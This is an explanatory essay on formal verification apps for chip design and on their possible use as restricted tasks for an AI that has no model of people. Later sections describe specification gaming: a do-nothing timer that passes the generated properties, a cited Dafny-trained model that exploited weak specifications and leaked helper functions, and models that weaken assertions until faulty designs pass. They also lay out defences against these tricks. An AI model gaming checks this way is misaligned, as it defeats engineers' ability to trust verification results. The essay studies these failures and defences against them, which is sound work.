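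Do and colleagues tested ConnChecker on two production chips from Infineon, a radar sensor and a much larger automotive microcontroller. They selected 36 cases, each with a single failure, and compared the time needed with and without the program. The table gives average times in minutes, with the manual time first. Paths of up to 17 segments are from the radar sensor, and longer ones are from the microcontroller.

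| Segments in the path | Cases per group | Working path, but check fails | No path | Blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | 2 | 2.1 → 1.3 | 1.6 → 1.1 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 10.0 → 3.0 | 15.4 → 3.8 | 2.3 → 2.5 |
| 16 or 17 | 3 | 11.5 → 3.5 | 16.1 → 3.8 | 12.7 → 3.8 |
| 40 to 47 | 6 | 24.9 → 5.5 | 25.9 → 7.4 | 23.7 → 5.6 |

Over all 36 cases, the total fell from 10.1 hours to 2.7. The slowest manual diagnosis took just over 30 minutes, and the largest saving was about 80 percent. On the shortest paths the program saved at most a minute and a half, and in two cases it was slightly slower than an engineer. (Do and colleagues report savings of roughly 60 percent for blocked paths of 5 to 10 segments, but their own measurements for paths of 6 to 8 segments show almost none.)

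The cases may not be typical. The same twelve path lengths appear in all three groups, which suggests that the team put three different failures into the same twelve connections. Do and colleagues don't say who did the manual debugging or how well those engineers knew the chips. The engineers' knowledge could matter a great deal, because the paper names mixed analogue and digital connections as a main cause of long debugging times. These connections can have several possible paths, and finding the right one takes detailed knowledge of the design.

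ConnChecker analyses all the candidate paths and leaves the engineer to choose among them. There were always fewer than five on these chips. ConnChecker also treats a 64-bit bus as 64 separate connections, which is slow. It can report all the faults on a path in a single run, which should save engineers from repeating the analysis after each repair, but Do and colleagues tested only single faults.

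Machine learning can also help sort failures, and SemiWiki reports that engineers already use it to group large numbers of errors from checks on signals that cross between clocks. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), a survey of 604 participants, found that debugging and root-cause analysis were among the leading uses of AI. About 83 percent used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9 percent had integrated it broadly into their verification work, and trust was one of the main barriers. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 83 percent doesn't measure the use of language models alone.

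### Waivers and unfinished proofs

Once engineers understand a failure, they may decide to accept it. At Microsemi, the connectivity app found two analogue sources connected to the same destination. The engineers learned that this was allowed as long as the chip never enabled both sources at once. Only someone who knew the analogue design could supply that condition.

A plain waiver for the shared wire would hide the warning even if a later version enabled both sources together. Recording the condition as a property, such as `!(en_a && en_b)`, and proving it on every version would be safer. Microsemi kept finding the same problem in new variants of its product, so the extra work would be worthwhile.

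A waiver can also become wrong when the design changes. In the original timer, an engineer could reasonably waive the report that `count == 0` is unknown after reset, because the unknown value does no harm there. In the later version with fewer gates, that value can trigger a false interrupt. The old waiver would still suppress the report, but a separate check on `irq` could catch the problem.

Vendors have automated some of these decisions. The lint repair flow that Siemens presented in 2025 can also waive warnings automatically. An automatic waiver makes sense when a proof shows that the problem can't occur, as with a warning about the clamped array index. The proof must be rerun whenever the RTL changes. A proof can't settle other waivers, such as one for software that reads COUNT before the first countdown.

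Unfinished proofs require the most knowledge of formal methods. An engineer has to decide whether the tool has searched far enough. A search of 20 cycles, for example, is too short for a timer whose shortest delay is 100 cycles. A DeepChip user says Cadence's coverage app helps with this by measuring how useful a bounded proof is.

The engineer can also simplify the design so that the proof finishes, a technique called abstraction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Fundamentals Remain Non-Negotiable In The New Verification Revolution* describes it as keeping the behaviour that matters to a property and removing the rest. For the timer, an engineer could let the tool load any value into `count` instead of an entry from `period`. The tool could then set the delay to zero and find the lost interrupt within a few cycles.

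Suppose an engineer replaces a timer with a simplified version that allows every delay the real one can produce, along with many others. If a tool proves that an assertion never fails on the simplified timer, the proof also holds for the real one. But a property requiring at least 100 cycles between start and interrupt would fail on the simplified timer even though the real one satisfies it. Tools automatically leave out logic that can't affect a property, but choosing a more drastic simplification usually takes an experienced engineer.

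### From apps to hand-written properties

Some teams use apps as a first step towards writing their own properties. Siemens' *Do Formal Apps Help D&V Engineers Cross the Chasm* (2015) describes a team at Oracle that started with the connectivity and register apps. Encouraged by the results, the engineers tried to prove the complete behaviour of some well-suited blocks. On others, they wrote properties to look for bugs where they did not fully trust simulation. They found 79 bugs with these techniques, and one previously sceptical designer wanted to use formal verification first on his next design.

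Oracle's case shows that the apps left plenty for skilled engineers to find. Siemens says the case appears to "conclusively prove" that apps lead teams to adopt formal verification permanently, but one successful team can't prove that. Siemens also concedes that the transition may have been less smooth than Oracle's account suggests.

The main evidence on industry-wide adoption comes from a survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group. SemiWiki's *The state of IC and ASIC functional verification* gives the figures for chips, and Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* gives those for FPGAs, which customers can reprogram. Both sets appear to come from the 2022 edition. The growth rates for chips come from Siemens' *Part 9*, also on the 2022 edition, and Sigasi's summary of the 2024 edition.

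| Measure | Hand-written properties | Automatic apps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chip projects | 35% | 32% |
| Share of FPGA projects | Almost 25% | Over 15% |
| Annual growth, 2022 edition | 4.2% | 6% |
| Annual growth, 2024 edition | 5.8% | 8.7% |

Apps were slightly less common than hand-written properties but spreading faster. A project can use both, so the two shares can't be added together to get the total use of formal verification. About half of all projects with more than 10 million gates used hand-written properties.

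Comparisons across editions of the survey are unreliable. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that the survey stopped recruiting from industry lists in 2024 and switched to a company that supplies participants. It advises against comparing exact values from before and after the change. The survey's 2024 report, Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), contradicts this account of recruitment, saying that its sample came from industry lists.

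Siemens published a 2026 edition in September, based on 320 participants from chip projects and 284 from FPGA projects. The announcement, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), emphasises that only 5 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, but gives no adoption figures for formal apps. The supporting charts are in a separate download, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026).

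Murphy (2024), in *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, attributes about half of reported formal use to apps. He argues that harder proofs still need specialists, who often work in separate teams. For example, an app can check a single state machine for deadlock, but checking several that interact takes more knowledge of the design. This difference in difficulty is real, although Murphy's article grew out of a conversation with the head of Axiomise, a company that sells such expertise.

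### Errors in the app itself

A pass is also reliable only if the app works correctly. The template may state the wrong rule, the app may misread the RTL, or the proof engine may have a bug. The vendor has to fix such errors, but the chip company has good reason to test the app because it pays if a faulty design reaches the factory.

Failures are easier to check than passes because an engineer can replay a failure's waveform in a simulator, while a pass usually comes with nothing to replay. Some SAT solvers can write out their proofs for a simpler program to check, but that check would not reveal a wrong template or a misreading of the RTL.

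Microsemi's engineers recommend first running a few small cases with known results, some that should pass and some that should fail. These cases need careful selection. Suppose the array template says `<=` where it should say `<`, so the app checks that the timer's index is at most 10 although the last table entry is number 9:

| Version of the timer | Correct template | Faulty template |
|---|---|---|
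| No clamp, so the index can reach 15 | Fails | Fails |
| Faulty clamp that lets 10 through | Fails | Passes |
| Correct clamp | Passes | Passes |

Only the second version exposes the error. An engineer who tested the app on the other two would conclude that it worked.

Teams can also insert faults into the real design, as Marvell did with its wiring, and see whether the properties detect them. This tests the templates on that design, but it can miss an error that affects only unusual code. Cover points and reports of vacuous passes also help, and they showed that most of OpenTitan's generated register assertions could never trigger.

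People can also check which parts of the design a proof used. Cadence calls these parts the proof core. One of DeepChip's users relies on the proof core to find logic that no property checks. It could also expose some bad templates. If the app mistakenly generated `sel < 16`, the proof would use none of the timer's logic, because a four-bit number is always below 16.

A team can look for engine bugs by proving the same properties with a second engine or, better, with another vendor's tool, because two engines in one product may share the code that reads the RTL and could make the same mistake. The team can also run the proven assertions in simulation. If one fails, either the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong, or the simulator and the proof tool interpret the RTL differently, as they can when a value is unknown.

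## Generated properties as tasks for a restricted AI

People do much of the work around a formal app, but once they have fixed the design, assumptions and properties, a machine can decide whether the circuit passes. Some AI safety researchers are interested in such tasks because an AI that works only on formal problems might not need to know anything about people.

### Why avoid models of people

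Kumar and Garrabrant make the case for AI systems without human models in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean anything a system has learned about how people think or judge, such as a prediction of which designs they will approve. Their first concern is auditing. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and the engineers like the result. If the AI knows nothing about people, the design is probably good. If it can predict what engineers approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, and their judgement is no longer an independent check.

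They also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that understands people, because this understanding would help it manipulate them. A detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. A system that predicts goal-directed people might also develop goal-directed parts of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

STEM AI, a related proposal, would train a powerful model only on problems from science, engineering and mathematics. *Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes highly specialised AIs that can act only through theorem provers, and describes this sandbox as guaranteed to be safe. Even if that guarantee holds for theorem proving, it doesn't extend to chip design, because a circuit the AI designs leaves the sandbox when someone manufactures it.

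The main difficulty is finding useful work for such an AI. Kumar and Garrabrant say that people, or systems that don't model people, would have to turn useful goals into "well-specified, human-independent tasks". A formal app does part of this job, since it contains no model of people and turns a design into problems with definite answers. Kumar and Garrabrant don't discuss chip design, so applying their argument to formal apps is an inference.

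*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how an AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification. For the timer, the RTL and the assumptions about software would be the world model, the properties would be the specification, and the proof tool would be the verifier.

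The comparison is imperfect because Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every effect that matters for safety, whereas the timer's RTL describes a single circuit. They also want a proof certificate that others can audit, and formal apps usually report only a pass. But they point out that it is hard to write a specification that closely matches what its author intended, and this problem affects chips as much as any other system.

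Critics of formal verification for AI safety point out that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that nobody can model a human body or a society precisely enough. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses some proposals that depend on microbiology far beyond the state of the art. The modeling objection is weaker for chips, because RTL is already a formal description and the industry relies on factories to reproduce it. A proof about the RTL still doesn't rule out manufacturing defects.

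The same speaker welcomes using AI to build formally verified tools but says that this can't replace work on AI safety, and that an AI limited to such tasks couldn't compete with general AI. That seems right, since a company that wants help with contracts or customer service has no use for an AI that only repairs circuits. Chip design could at most be one area where a restricted AI is useful enough to build.

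### A task package

Call the complete set of files for one such problem a task package. For the timer with the unclamped table index, it would contain:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| RTL | The timer's code, which the AI may change |
| Frozen assumptions | The clock, the reset sequence and any limits on inputs, which the AI may not change |
| Generated properties | The array rule and the other general rules, plus the properties from the register map and the connection table |
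| Checker | The app and its proof engine, which return a pass or a counterexample |

The AI submits new RTL, and the checker returns a waveform if a property fails. No engineer comments on the attempt, so the AI doesn't learn from the feedback what engineers like. Some of this information still reaches the AI if engineers reject finished designs and revise the package. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a similar effect, in which people repeatedly debug a system until its output passes their audit, but expect this effect to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people.

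The package must freeze the app and its settings, and the checker must regenerate the general properties from each submission. The app's original property for the timer shows why. It required `sel` to be below 10, but software can still write 12 to `sel` after a designer clamps the index, so the property fails even though the repair is correct. Regenerating the properties lets correct repairs pass, but it also lets the AI remove a property by removing the code it came from.

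### Who writes the intent

Suppose engineers prepared packages for four different tasks:

| Task | Who wrote the intent | What the generated properties leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an out-of-range index | The app's vendor, in the array rule, and the timer's designer, in the existing code | What the timer should do with an illegal value |
| Build registers from a map | Whoever wrote the map | What each field is for, and often whether hardware or software has priority |
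| Wire blocks from a table | Whoever wrote the table | Connections that no row lists |
| Design a timer from nothing | Nobody yet | The delay, the countdown and the interrupt |

The two middle tasks have the most complete specifications, but they don't need an AI. OpenTitan's register tool already builds registers from a file, and ST-Ericsson's scripts generated wiring from a spreadsheet. Ordinary programs like these give the same output every time, and engineers can inspect them. An AI might use fewer gates or handle unusual buses, but most of the human work goes into getting the register map or the wiring table right.

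Repair is a better use of AI because it has no fixed procedure. The array rule needs no work from the chip's designers, and the existing code records most of what they want. Repairing logic errors can be harder than it looks, though. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), which describes a system that repairs RTL using counterexamples from a proof tool, reviews earlier work on repair. In that earlier work, a program called RTLFixer corrected 98.5 percent of the compilation errors in its test set, but feedback from simulation gave only limited improvement on logic errors.

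The fourth task is the most valuable but the least suitable, because it requires the work that people use an app to avoid. To specify a new timer, someone has to write properties for when the interrupt comes, what happens if software clears `done` in the same cycle, and how the timer restarts.

### A timer that never counts

The gap in the fourth task becomes clear if we look for the easiest circuit that passes. Keep the two fields of CTRL and the wire from `done` to `irq`, and replace everything else in the timer with two lines:

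```systemverilog
assign count = 0;
assign done  = 0;
```

This timer never counts and never raises an interrupt. The checks give these results:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Array index | No property | The code no longer reads a table |
| State-machine deadlock | No property | The code has no state machine |
| Unknown value on `irq` | Passes | `irq` is always 0 |
| Unknown value in data that software reads | Passes | COUNT always reads as 0 |
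| Wiring to input 5 | Passes | Input 5 equals `irq` |
| CTRL returns what software wrote | Passes | `en` and `sel` still work |
| After software clears `done`, it is 0 | Passes | `done` is always 0 |
| Only the hardware changes COUNT | Passes | COUNT never changes |

The working timer does worse than the one that does nothing. Software can read an unknown value from COUNT before the first countdown, and the property about clearing `done` fails when the count reaches zero in the same cycle. If developers rewarded an AI during training for each property that passed, the training would favour the timer that does nothing.

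Weak specifications have already let a language model earn rewards in software tasks without solving them, even though the verifier worked correctly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded when the verifier accepted them. One task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same non-negative number could pass. Other tasks accidentally included a helper function that contained the answer, and the model called it. The model's outputs quickly became short and repetitive.

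*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) suggests measuring three things separately in such cases: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program is tied to the specification its author supplied, and whether that specification expresses what the author meant. The two-line timer would do well on the first two and fail the third.

### Frozen assumptions and comparison with the old design

The simplest defence is to stop the AI from changing the assumptions. Otherwise, the AI could assume that software never writes more than 9 to `sel`, and pass the index check without repairing anything. The checker should reject any submission that contains an `assume` statement, and take the clocks, resets and black boxes from the package.

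Assumptions can also enter less obviously. *Verified but Vacuous* examines a kind of program whose code includes a list of expected results. Dafny assumes these results are correct during the proof and checks them only when the program runs, so the program can pass verification even if they are wrong. A ban on new assumptions takes little effort and makes sense for every package, but it doesn't rule out the timer that never counts, which passes under the original assumptions.

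For a repair, the best defence is to compare the new design with the old one. The tool gives both copies the same inputs and the same starting value for `count`, and tries to prove that they behave alike whenever software uses legal values:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) write_ctrl |-> (wdata_sel < 10));
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  irq_old == irq_new);
```

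A second assertion compares the data that software reads. The assumption applies only to this comparison, and the index check still runs without it.

The correct repair passes. When `sel` is below 10, the clamped index equals `sel`, so two copies that start a cycle in the same state also end it in the same state. Induction proves this immediately. The timer that never counts fails within a few cycles, because its COUNT always reads as 0, while the old COUNT holds a delay of at least 100 soon after the start. A timer that counts properly but never sets `done` would match the old one throughout a 20-cycle search, because the shortest delay is 100 cycles. The checker must therefore require a full proof.

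The assumption excludes illegal writes from the whole run. If the property only required the two interrupts to match in cycles where `sel` is below 10, a correct repair would fail. Software could write 12, start the timer, and then write 3 while the countdown is still running. The old timer would then be counting down from an undefined number and the new one from 1,000, so the interrupts might not match.

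However, the assumption also allows a faulty new timer to pass both the index check and the comparison. The timer could work normally until software writes 13 to `sel`, then stop working until the next reset. To catch this, an engineer could drop the assumption and have the old copy receive a 9 whenever software writes a larger number. The two interrupts would then have to match for every possible write. But somebody has to choose 9, and the old design gives no reason to prefer it to any other entry.

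The comparison also preserves bugs. If the old timer loses its interrupt when software clears `done` at the wrong moment, the new one must lose it too. That is acceptable for a package about the table index, and probably better than letting the AI change unrelated behaviour.

The same check would work for other tasks in which the goal is to preserve the old behaviour, such as reducing the number of gates. It would reject the smaller timer from the section on unknown values, which can raise a false interrupt after power-up. It can't check a new design in the same way because there is no old version to compare, though a team could write a reference model first. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) mentions an earlier program, FormalRTL, that compares generated RTL with a reference model in C. In that case, whoever writes the C model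 specifies the intended behaviour.

### Cover points and inserted faults

Cover points work for new designs as well as repairs. An app could apply a general rule that every output must be able to take both values, which needs no knowledge of timers. For this block it would write `cover property (@(posedge clk) $rose(irq))`, and the timer that never counts would fail. But a slightly longer circuit would pass:

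```systemverilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst || clear_done)  done <= 0;
  else if (en)            done <= 1;
```

This timer raises its interrupt one cycle after software sets `en`, whatever delay software chose. More cover points would force the AI to write a more elaborate circuit, but not necessarily a correct one. For instance, a register that inverts all its bits every cycle would satisfy a cover point on every bit of COUNT. Cover points can show that an interrupt is possible, but an assertion is needed to require it at the right time, and someone who knows the delays has to write that assertion.

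Engineers can also test a package before they use it by putting deliberate faults into a working design. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, use such faults to reject assertions that are vacuous or can't tell a faulty circuit from a good one. On the timer with the clamp, five faults would give these results:

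| Inserted fault | Generated properties | Comparison with the old timer |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp removed | Detected | Missed |
| `en` is 1 after reset | Detected | Detected |
| `done` never set | Missed | Detected |
| `done` branches in the wrong order | Missed | Detected |
| Two table entries exchanged | Missed | Detected |

(The table assumes that the register app generates the cautious property about clearing `done`, which excludes the cycle in which the hardware sets it.)

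The two methods together detect all five faults. The comparison misses the removed clamp because it covers only legal values, but the array rule detects that fault. For a new design, only the checks in the middle column are available, and they miss the three faults that concern the timer's job.

Even without an old design, engineers can insert faults into the AI's submission to look for parts that no property checks. In the timer that never counts, changing `count = 0` to `count = 1` would go undetected, which shows that no property specifies the value of COUNT. An engineer would have to decide what it should be.

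It would also help to keep some checks out of the package. Kumar and Garrabrant compare an overfitted system to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Similarly, if an AI has worked for a long time to satisfy a set of properties, satisfying them is weaker evidence than passing tests it did not work with. The old simulation tests could serve this purpose for a repair, but someone has to write tests for a new design.

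### Names and comments in the code

Task packages contain some information about people. A reader can infer from `irq`, `test_mode` and `clear_done` that the timer serves a processor, that someone tests the chip, and that software responds to the interrupt. Real files may also contain authors' names, dates and complaints about old bugs.

A program could delete the comments and consistently replace every name in the RTL, the tables and the properties with a neutral one, such as `v17`. Engineers would keep the list of replacements so they could restore the names. Any step that depends on names would have to run before the renaming. For example, a step in Cadence's patent uses names to guess which signal indicates when a value matters.

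Several experiments suggest that removing comments costs little but removing names costs more:

- *hdl2v* (2025) trained a model on pairs of designs in VHDL and Verilog, two languages for RTL. Removing the comments had only a small effect on its performance, whereas replacing the variable names made it significantly worse.
- *VeriLoC* (2025) predicts which lines of RTL will cause timing or layout problems. With comments, the F1 score of one version, a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, rose by 0.06 for both kinds of problem.
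- *RTLocating* (2026) looks for the part of a design that an engineer needs to change. When neutral names replaced the original ones, methods based on matching text became much worse, while methods that also use the circuit's structure lost less.

*When Names Disappear* (2025), a study of ordinary software, found that language models given the original names summarised a class by its purpose, for example as a caching mechanism. When the names were removed, the models often described the code line by line instead of stating its purpose. The summaries hardly changed for short competition problems, where names carry little meaning.

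Hiding the code's purpose from a restricted AI is partly intentional. The AI can clamp an index without knowing that the block is a timer. The drop in performance is also uncertain, because these experiments used models trained on code with ordinary names, or tested them on such code. A model trained only on neutral names might do better.

Renaming can't remove everything, because even abstract tasks reveal a little about their origins, as Kumar and Garrabrant note. The timer's ten delays, for example, range from 100 to 1,000 cycles, which suggests a designer who counts in tens. That is probably harmless, and far less information than any language model contains. Stripping names makes sense only for an AI that hasn't learned about people elsewhere, since replacing `irq` with `v17` doesn't remove what a model learned from the internet.

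### Commercial agents in 2026

The agents that chip design companies now sell don't meet this condition. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), Cadence's ChipStack, Synopsys' AgentEngineer and Siemens' Fuse combine a reasoning model with established design software. The model proposes code or a next step, a tool such as Jasper or Questa checks it, and the model uses the result to try again. Siemens' toolkit for Questa One has separate agents for lint, clock crossings, planning, debugging and writing RTL, and works with general coding assistants such as Claude Code.

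*AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from Synopsys, Nvidia and Google, shows how the language model in Synopsys' GenFV works with the company's proof tool. The model receives the RTL, a written specification, a test plan and similar examples from a database of assertions. The proof tool then runs the model's properties. In one mode, the model corrects its own syntax errors and vacuous properties.

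Such a system needs to understand what engineers mean, so it is almost the opposite of a restricted AI. It may also propose its own assumptions, which a task package would forbid. The proof engine limits which answers count as correct without limiting what the model knows about people.

Synopsys' system also has the most trouble with understanding intent. Synopsys scored sets of generated properties out of 100 on how well they verified the design, whether they raised false failures and whether they followed coding guidelines. The best scores were 75 for a queue and 61 for an arbiter. No version scored above 5 on a scheduler for PCIe, a connection standard for computer components. Synopsys concludes that the system "struggles to understand verification intent" on highly complex designs.

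One of Nvidia's uses, generating helper properties with a language model, comes much closer to a task for a restricted AI. The model works from a property that engineers have already chosen, and it changes neither the design nor the goal. For one property of a linked list, the proof tool had no result after 12 hours. The model proposed 50 helpers, and with the 26 that were correct, the tool finished the proof in about two minutes. For two other properties, helpers let the tool search about ten cycles deeper, but the proofs remained unfinished.

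Helper properties give an AI little opportunity to cheat. If an AI proposed the false helper "`sel` never exceeds 7" for the timer, the tool would refute it and the checker would discard it. A useless helper wastes time, but it can't make a false property pass, as long as the checker proves each helper before using it and the proof engine has no bugs. The AI also doesn't need to know why anyone wants the original property. The value of the result still depends on that property, which somebody has to choose.

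The companies advertise large gains in speed for their agents. Tom's Hardware stresses that every figure comes from the vendors or their customers, and that they measure different things:

| Source | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One cycle of checking RTL, which previously took five weeks |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster | Time to checked RTL, compared with its own tools without agents |
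| Synopsys | Twice as fast, up to 5 times in some cases | From specification to verified RTL, compared with four to six months of a team's work |
| Fujitsu, quoted by Synopsys | 10 to 30 percent | Productivity in writing RTL |

The smaller figures are easier to believe because they compare the agents with a team's whole effort or come from a customer. Cadence also says its agent has reached "Level 5", its term for full autonomy, but a Cadence manager told Tom's Hardware that the claim applied to a demonstration in a single domain. Synopsys says people will still approve the important steps.

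### Using properties to guide new RTL

Tan and colleagues tested whether formal properties help a language model design circuits from a written description. The model first writes assertions from the description. The system translates these back into plain language and adds the translations to the prompt, which makes unstated requirements explicit. The model then writes the RTL, and an open-source proof tool checks it against the assertions. If an assertion fails, the model examines the counterexample and corrects the RTL, the description or the assertion.

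They tried five general language models on parts of a floating-point unit, parts of the OR1200 processor, and CVDP, a public collection of design problems. Each model wrote ten versions of every circuit, with at most one round of corrections per version. Separate tests then decided whether each version was correct. The table gives the average share of correct versions:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Description only | With assertions in the prompt | With corrections as well |
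|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point unit | 9 | 4.9% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| OR1200 | 38 | 17.0% | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| CVDP | 76 | 39.1% | 47.0% | 50.1% |

(The paper's text gives 39.3 percent as the starting point for CVDP, but its detailed results average 39.1.)

The gains are substantial, especially on the two sets from real designs, although most versions of those circuits were still wrong. Counterexamples alone helped much less. Without the assertions in the prompt, corrections did not improve DeepSeek-V4's results on the floating-point unit and raised its share on OR1200 only from 12 to 18 percent. With both assertions and counterexamples, it reached 22 percent on the floating-point unit and 40 percent on OR1200. The full method took about 70 percent longer per task on the floating-point unit and 65 percent longer on OR1200.

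The benefit also depended on the model. On the floating-point unit, GPT-5.4 went from 11 to 39 correct versions out of 90, while the weaker DeepSeek-Coder went from none to 4. A restricted AI that had never learned from human text might be as poor at using counterexamples as the weaker model. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the same general concern, that modelling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks.

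The experiment supports using a proof tool to guide an AI, but it doesn't show that a task package would work. People wrote the description that supplied the intent, and no formal app generated the properties. The model could also rewrite a failed assertion, which is reasonable when the assertion may be wrong. But if passing were the only goal, the model could weaken the assertion until its circuit passed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found a related problem in software. When language models received faulty code along with the requirement, some of the specifications they wrote let the faulty code pass. This happened more often because the specifications matched the fault than because they were too weak.

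One of Tan and colleagues' examples, a 16-bit divider, shows how much the choice of properties matters. They print three of its assertions. The remainder must be smaller than the divisor, it must fit in 8 bits, and dividing by 1 must return the original number with no remainder. A circuit that always gives a remainder of 0, and a quotient of 0 unless the divisor is 1, would pass all three. Their expanded description also contains the equation that defines division:

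```
dividend = quotient * divisor + remainder
```

A divider's outputs must satisfy dividend = divisor × quotient + remainder, with the remainder smaller than the divisor. These conditions allow only one answer for each nonzero divisor, so no trivial circuit can satisfy them. Arithmetic blocks are therefore better candidates for a restricted AI than timers, because their results already have a short, complete mathematical definition. Someone still has to decide what happens on division by zero and how many cycles the circuit may take.

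Tan and colleagues don't report how many versions passed every assertion and then failed the separate tests. That number would show how often a model satisfies generated properties with a circuit that doesn't work.
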